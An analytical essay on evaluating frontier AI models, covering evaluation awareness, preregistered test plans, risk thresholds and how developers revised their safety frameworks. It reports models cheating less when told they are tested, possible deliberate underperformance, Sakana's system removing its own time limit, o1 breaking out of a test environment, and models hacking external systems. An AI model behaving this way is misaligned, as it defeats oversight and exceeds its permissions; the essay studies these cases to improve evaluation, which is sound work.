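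A model can notice that it is being tested without acting differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to detecting changes in behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and had another model judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice. The judge found a clear connection in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much.

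In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

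These findings concern how models behave, and they matter most for claims about honesty or safety. For a claim about ability, testers can often tell the model it is being tested and ask it to do its best. A model might still fail on purpose, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. Testers can look for this by announcing the test on some tasks and not on others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether four models could tell an evaluation from real use, and testers could run the same check before any sensitive test.

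Testers with access to a model's internal workings could run a better check by suppressing its awareness of the test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need such access and cites the use of such access on Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo would benefit from this policy, but the argument is sound for any model that can hide what it suspects. The burden falls mainly on developers, who would have to let outsiders examine valuable and closely guarded software. Suppressing one internal state may also disturb others, so a lower score could simply mean that the testers had damaged the model.

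### When nobody knows the right test

Sometimes neither side knows enough to write a good test. People who had never seen an AI agent probably wouldn't have thought to write a rule about agents that read the file containing the answers. The usual remedy is to run a pilot study first, in which the testers may try anything, change the questions and look at every result. They then freeze the plan and apply it to new questions, and only those results count. This takes longer and uses up the pilot questions, but it prevents the testers from fitting the threshold to the final results.

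A branching plan covers surprises that the testers can partly foresee. It specifies what they will do if, for example, the company replaces the model or more than a tenth of the questions turn out to be faulty. For surprises without a branch, the plan can name referees and require them to decide without knowing which decision would help the model. Too many branches make a plan hard to check, but giving referees too much freedom could bring back the problem the plan was meant to solve.

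### Proving the date without revealing the plan

Publishing a test plan can leak the test, just as publishing the questions can. Testers can avoid this by keeping the plan private and publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. They post the hash on a site that records the date, then release the plan after the test so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed. Changing one comma in the plan would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256.

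Hashes have two weaknesses. If the secret file contains only a whole-number threshold between 50 and 100, a developer can hash all 51 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of ten different thresholds and later reveal the convenient one. Both sides should therefore register a single hash, in a place where others would notice any extras, and set a date for releasing the file.

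### Rivals who design one test

A hash can show that a plan was written before the results came in, but the plan may still be unfair. One way to make it fairer is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a single test together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to rounds of critique and reply. Hodel and West did part of this when they showed Webb their letter puzzles in advance, but in a full collaboration they would also have agreed with Webb on whether counting was part of the claim.

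The largest example is a study of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 256 people. Supporters of two rival theories agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted about brain activity while people looked at images. One theory predicted lasting synchronization between areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. The other predicted a burst of activity towards the front when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing. Neither camp gave up its theory. Both had to accept which predictions had failed, but they still disagreed about how much the failures mattered.

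The project took about seven years from the first meeting to publication. A company may release several models in one year, so rivals in AI cannot start over for each one. They could agree once on a method for making tests and apply it to each new model.

### A specimen

Suppose a developer claims that its model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a written description, and a sceptic doubts it. They might sign the following plan, in which the numbers are illustrative.

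| Part of the plan | What both sides agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | After reading two pages of rules, the model can find the legal moves in a board game it has never met |
| Task family | Games from a public recipe, with 25 to 81 squares, four to six kinds of piece, and movement rules from a list of 40 |
| Questions | A program generates 100 games on the day of the test, using that evening's lottery numbers as its starting point |
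| Scoring | For each game, the model sees ten positions, each with two wordings of the rules, and lists every legal move for one piece. It solves the game if at least 19 of the 20 lists are exactly right |
| Conditions | One dated version of the model, in a harness that any customer can use, with written reasoning but no internet access or programs. The prompt says that this is a test |
| Elicitation | The developer has ten working days and 50 practice games to choose a prompt and settings, and then freezes them |
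| Human check | A month earlier, adults who enjoy board games try 100 other games from the recipe. If they solve fewer than 70, the two sides revise the recipe before testing any model |
| Publication | The testers publish every answer within 30 days, and neither side can stop them |

The lottery numbers keep the games secret from everyone, including the testers, until the last moment. The scoring counts games instead of separate answers because a model that misreads one rule will probably make the same mistake in several positions. A model can get one list wrong in a game and still solve it. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of the lists right would solve about 74% of the games, and one that got 97.5% right would solve about 91%.

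The verdict depends on how many of the 100 games the model solves.

| Games solved | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
| 85 or more | **Pass.** The sceptic accepts that the model can apply new rules to board games of this kind |
| 81 to 84 | **Inconclusive.** Neither side cites the result as support. They may repeat the test once with 100 new games |
| 80 or fewer | **Fail.** The developer accepts that the model cannot do this reliably under these conditions |

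Before signing, they can calculate how often these boundaries would mislead them.

| Share of all such games the model can solve | Chance of a pass | Chance of an inconclusive result | Chance of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 82% | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| 90% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

The test distinguishes a model that can solve 90% of the games from one that can solve 75%, but it is unreliable for models in between. With more games, the two sides could make finer distinctions. Allowing one repeat after an inconclusive result raises the weaker model's chance of passing only from about 1.1% to 1.2%.

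They also agree on what to do if something goes wrong.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model during the test | Start again with new games, once |
| Someone disputes an answer key within two weeks | Three referees rule without seeing the model's answers. The next of 20 reserve games, which the model has also taken, replaces a faulty one. More than ten faulty games make the test void |
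| The software crashes or a filter blocks a question | Ask again up to three times, then mark the answer wrong |
| The model gets answers from somewhere other than the rules | Count that game as unsolved and publish the transcript |
| On 40 extra games, the model solves at least eight more when the prompt does not mention a test | Treat a fail as inconclusive, because the model may have held back |

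If the model passes, the sceptic could still object that its training had dense coverage of such games, because the developer could make practice games from the public recipe. The plan therefore includes a second type of game, perhaps played with cards. A third party designs it, keeps it secret, and publishes a hash of its rules on the day the two sides sign. If the model passes on the board games, it plays 100 of these games under the same scoring and the same three regions. If it passes again, the sceptic must accept that it can learn unfamiliar games from written rules, at least for these two types. If it fails, the developer keeps only the narrower claim about board games. An inconclusive result leaves the wider claim open.

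## How shifting thresholds distort risk assessment

A company with a finished model must release it with extra safeguards, release it without them, or hold it back, even if test results are inconclusive. Each choice treats some claim about the model as true or false, so how much evidence the company should require depends partly on the consequences of being wrong.

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. He compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People reasonably want much better evidence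 about the drug.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. C_fa is the cost of a false alarm, which means taking precautions against a harmless model, and C_miss is the cost of treating a dangerous model as harmless. A developer who takes precautions loses (1 − p) × C_fa on average through error, and one who does not loses p × C_miss. Precautions are the better choice when the second figure is larger, which happens when

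> p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

For example, suppose that filters for a model cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model can help people make weapons. A false alarm wastes $10 million, and a miss costs $990 million, the harm minus the money saved on filters. The filters are worth buying if the probability that the model can help is above 1%. At 5%, going without them costs $50 million on average, five times their price. At 0.5%, it costs only $5 million. If the filters would prevent only $500 million of harm, the threshold rises to 2%.

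With a threshold this low, a failed test may not be reassuring. Suppose p starts at 10%, and a model without the capability would fail the test 95% of the time. Because the testers' prompts are mediocre, a model with the capability would also fail 20% of the time. A failure then lowers p only to 2.3%, so the developer should still buy the filters. If better elicitation cuts the 20% to 5%, a failure lowers p to 0.6%, and the developer can do without them. Weak prompts are therefore a serious reason for caution when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, even though blaming them can sound like an excuse when the capability is useful.

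The rule also shows what someone assumes when they change a threshold. Suppose a developer agrees to act at 1%, gets an estimate of 3%, and then decides the threshold should have been 5%. For filters that cost $10 million, a 5% threshold is right only if they would prevent $200 million of harm instead of $1 billion. The developer may have a good reason to revise that figure, but the test result isn't one, because it doesn't measure how much harm a dangerous model would do.

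Nobody knows the cost of an engineered pandemic within a factor of ten, so people can choose figures that give the answer they want. False alarms can also delay training and use up computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

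### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences of being wrong. This approach is attractive for AI because a developer's staff would no longer decide how much risk the public should bear.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports 3%. Jeffrey answered that people can hold a degree of belief without accepting anything. In 2000 Heather Douglas applied the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example was dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, and different experts counted different numbers on the same slides. Someone has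 to classify each borderline slide before anyone can calculate a probability. Calling the doubtful ones tumours leads to more false alarms, and calling them healthy leads to more misses.

AI testers make similar judgements when they decide whether a half-finished cyberattack counts as a success, and when they write survey questions. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the people who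 collect the evidence know roughly what threshold others will apply to it.

### When memorization matters for risk

If a model gives a terrorist correct instructions for a known weapon, the harm to victims is the same whether the model remembered the instructions or worked them out. Proof that it remembered them may support a sceptic's view of its intelligence, but doesn't reduce the risk.

Memorization matters when the harm depends on something new. A model that has memorized published attacks on old software could break into unpatched computers, but it would probably fail against well-maintained systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the company's highest level for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and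 carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Evidence that a model had recalled its attacks would count against its having met either condition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line for chemical and biological weapons. One threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a model might cross it through memory alone. Another concerns new weapons, which currently require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Making even a known weapon takes more than written instructions. Anthropic does not design its safeguards to block single facts such as the formula for sarin, because experts advised the company that the greater danger was a model helping, over many conversations, with long processes that often go wrong. A model that only recites might be of little use when an experiment fails in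 a way that no document describes.

An attacker can also pick targets that suit the model, so its average success on new targets may be weak evidence about the worst case.

### Unable to rule it out

Anthropic and other developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its framework, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the next step.

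The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from every threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new rule lacked a clear criterion, but it reversed the burden of proof, so uncertainty would lead to more safeguards.

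Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model had been far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters that block dangerous biological content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

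The decision fits the rule about costs, because the filters added only a moderate amount of computation and the possible harm was enormous. But Anthropic had changed some of its commitments shortly before. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the month of the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that attackers were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. That reasoning is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had published it well before it needed to meet the standard. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the EA Forum, criticized the company for changing its original promises.

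An announced precaution also may not cover every use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' use of the models for the first eleven months.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but waiting did not resolve the uncertainty, because the results were also ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

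### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that does AI research in almost every major version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The concern is that such a system could help develop its successors faster than anyone could assess them.

| Date | What would cross the threshold | Why Anthropic changed it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | New threshold, because progress might outpace the company's ability to assess risk |
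| March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level research, with a higher threshold for dramatically faster progress | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | The same, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
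| July 2026 | Replacing all the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the overall pace of progress | To exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown |

Opus 4.6 was the hardest test of the 2025 version. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model could not fully automate entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Its models did so well on the automated tests that the tests no longer helped much, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Five at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic did not follow up with the other eleven, whose answers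 suggested low risk, although some of them might also have misread the question.

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic published the rewrite. By July the entry-level threshold was gone, and the policy mentioned only that earlier thresholds might be sensible. Crossing the old threshold would mainly have obliged the company to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned behaviour, and it now publishes risk reports every three to six months anyway, so the removal matters less than it may seem. The larger change is that Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI considers it better to admit such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't keep, but says the overall effect will depend on how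 Anthropic and its rivals behave.

The July revision also made the threshold depend partly on conditions outside the model, such as the supply of chips. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the gain to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold (3 × 3). AI has then doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. If the shortage then ended, progress could accelerate sharply without any new ability in the model. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

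### Cyberattacks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that the company originally said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so it did not ban every highly capable model. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels to concentrate on whether risks reached "high" or "critical". The revised *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for those at the Critical level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

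On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It still had to work out much of its response. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, isolated the rest more strictly, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, it said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as the company's first model at the Critical level. As OpenAI had explained beforehand, only a group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

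OpenAI accepted the result under its existing definition of Critical, although it could have redefined the term to mean something slightly beyond what Astra could do. Its commitment on safeguards was weaker because it had not said in 2025 what safeguards would be enough. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the safeguards it built in 27 days met a standard or whether the standard had been set to fit them.

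Google DeepMind's framework, first published in May 2024, includes an alarm that should go off before a model reaches a critical level. In early 2025, a model would reach one such level if it helped attackers enough to make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alarm that year. The company judged that the model had not reached the level but that later versions might reach it within months, so it accelerated its work on safeguards. In September 2025 it dropped the tenfold saving and redefined the level as enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", explaining that it wanted to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but harder to test. Testers can estimate how much time and money a model saves an attacker, whereas expected harm also depends on how many people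 want to attack and how well others defend themselves.

### Developers near the line

Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is the clearest case of a definition that became narrower as models approached it. In March 2025 it covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 Anthropic revised it to require that a model substitute for scarce specialists, saying that it wanted to track the threat more closely. Anthropic then judged that its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

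That description sounds very close to the 2025 wording. Anthropic may still be right that help is less dangerous than a full substitute for an expert. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety reports, worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) about considering only that route to a weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that the verdict rested mostly on the model's failure to show expert judgement and original ideas in trials with people. Such trials are slow and hard to standardize, so close cases leave more room for judgement.

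Companies also relax requirements they find hard to meet. After its first year with the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that another set had not established the required safety margin for future growth in computing power. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that rushing had made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. These reasons are believable, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

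Developers can also exaggerate what their systems can do. In 2024 the Japanese start-up Sakana presented an "AI scientist" that wrote computer science papers, and said the papers met the standard of a leading conference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, the only judge was another AI, which seems to have accepted one paper out of eighty. A company can gain by telling investors that a system is brilliant and telling regulators that the same system is safely limited.

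### Warning signs that lose their force

Scott Alexander's September 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay is mainly about danger. Around 2010, he writes, people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers never wanted, and edit its own code or break out of its test environment. By 2024, AI systems had done versions of all these things, and almost nobody was frightened.

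Sakana's system rewrote its own code to remove the time limit on its experiments. Jimmy Koppel, who examined the case in depth, was unimpressed. The system's coding tool worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix, and removing the limit is an obvious fix for a message that time has run out. The second case involved "Strawberry", OpenAI's o1 model. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file but had accidentally made the file unreachable. The model found a badly configured part of the testers' computer and used it to create a new environment containing the file. OpenAI called this benign, but also an example of a model gathering resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

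Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and treats this as an ordinary computer fault. He finds it so hard to draw a red line because he does not think people are wrong to shrug at each case.

Dismissing a warning sign is sometimes justified. Suppose an observer once gave a dangerous system a 0.9 probability of removing its own limits and a harmless one a probability of 0.05. Seeing a system do this would favour danger by 18 to 1. Koppel's explanation might raise the second figure to 0.6 for systems that automatically fix errors, which would lower the ratio to 1.5 to 1. But his explanation doesn't cover a system that removes a limit after being told not to, or that hides the change. Anyone who explains away a warning sign should therefore say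 which version of it would still alarm them. Otherwise the next case will seem harmless just because the last one was.

Rad Geek People's Daily, a blog that replied to the essay, rejected Alexander's suggestion that intelligence always turns out to be made of unintelligent parts when examined closely, but that disagreement hardly affects the argument about danger. A more relevant objection is that people worried about AI take a small quirk, imagine a vastly more powerful system that shares it, and then treat the imagined system as evidence. This was a fair complaint about the excitement over Sakana, whose behaviour was weak evidence about a stronger system's goals.

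Events in 2026 suggest that Alexander's conclusion was too strong. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused training and, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, changed several of its safety practices. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But both companies reacted only after their models had entered other organizations' systems, which leaves much less time to prepare. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the OpenAI incident prompted it to review old records.

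### Sceptics and safety advocates

Sceptics who discount successes can distort an estimate of risk even when they are right about the mechanism. Alexander gives the example of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Several scientists had said that AI could not solve them without true understanding. When a GPT model solved them, the scientists suggested that its training data had contained the answers. They may have been right, but Alexander observes that nobody now claims such models can't use pronouns. In the filter example, a sceptic who dismisses a success as memorization and cuts p from 5% to 0.5% has cancelled the safeguards. The forecasters who expected slow progress on mathematics tests could have made the same mistake about a dangerous skill.

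Safety advocates can make the opposite error by treating success and failure as equally alarming. A model that hides its intentions well in a test is worrying. If it fails to hide them, someone can suggest that it recognized the test and pretended to be incompetent. Mowshowitz comes close to this when he discusses Anthropic's finding that its models are bad at covert action. He warns that a model with strong covert abilities might recognize the tests behind this finding, and says Anthropic is right to worry, "since the capabilities would be covert".

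Mowshowitz's suspicion is reasonable, because a model skilled at deception might well hide that skill. But anyone who draws no reassurance at all when a model fails a test of covert abilities is reasoning like the courts in the witch trials, where a denial did not count towards innocence. Mowshowitz avoids this error because he accepts that the models probably do lack strong covert abilities for now. Anyone who does not accept this should name a result that would reassure them, such as failure in a trial where researchers had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

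### Comparing the remedies

Outside judges can catch mistakes that a company has no incentive to look for. METR found the misreported survey answer. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged the company's evidence inadequate. METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and advises readers to use the original review.

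The review took about seven weeks and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. METR also relied partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Nobody has such evidence when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, a power that METR wants to end. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for having no outside evaluators for self-improvement in its report on GPT-5.5, though it had them for biology and cybersecurity, and argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

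Changing a threshold can also change when outsiders see the evidence. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public risk report leaves out important information. Raising that threshold therefore postpones compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an earlier review, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not do so for the August 2026 report.

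A default action for inconclusive results works faster than a review and does not depend on finding someone willing to judge the evidence. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 used "cannot rule out" this way, and both added safeguards while they were still uncertain. But once models pass every easy test, nobody can rule anything out, so the precaution becomes permanent and the company has a growing incentive to weaken the rule. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but nine months later it still had no clear answer about biological risk.

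Having several precautions with different costs would reduce that incentive. Suppose a company could either install the $10 million filters or delay the release, which would cost $200 million and prevent the same $1 billion of harm. Under the rule, the filters are worth buying when p is above 1%, but the delay is worthwhile only when p is above 20%. A company with an estimate of 3% would install the filters and release the model on time. Anthropic did something similar for automated research when it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did not first have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

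Publishing the reasons for each change takes the least effort of the three remedies and makes the other two easier to enforce. Anyone can track how Anthropic's thresholds have changed because the company keeps its old policies online and explains most revisions. But a company can nearly always find a respectable reason for a change that suits it. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses without apparent harm, and to act on obvious dangers their rules don't cover. He would allow rules to become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending, even if that sometimes means following a rule that now looks foolish.

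A company could set its threshold before the results come in by applying a new definition only to models it has not yet begun to test. If it cannot wait for the next model, it can judge the current one under both definitions and publish both results, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. Under that approach, Anthropic would have had to say whether Mythos 5 crossed the 2025 threshold for biological weapons as well as the one it wrote in May 2026.
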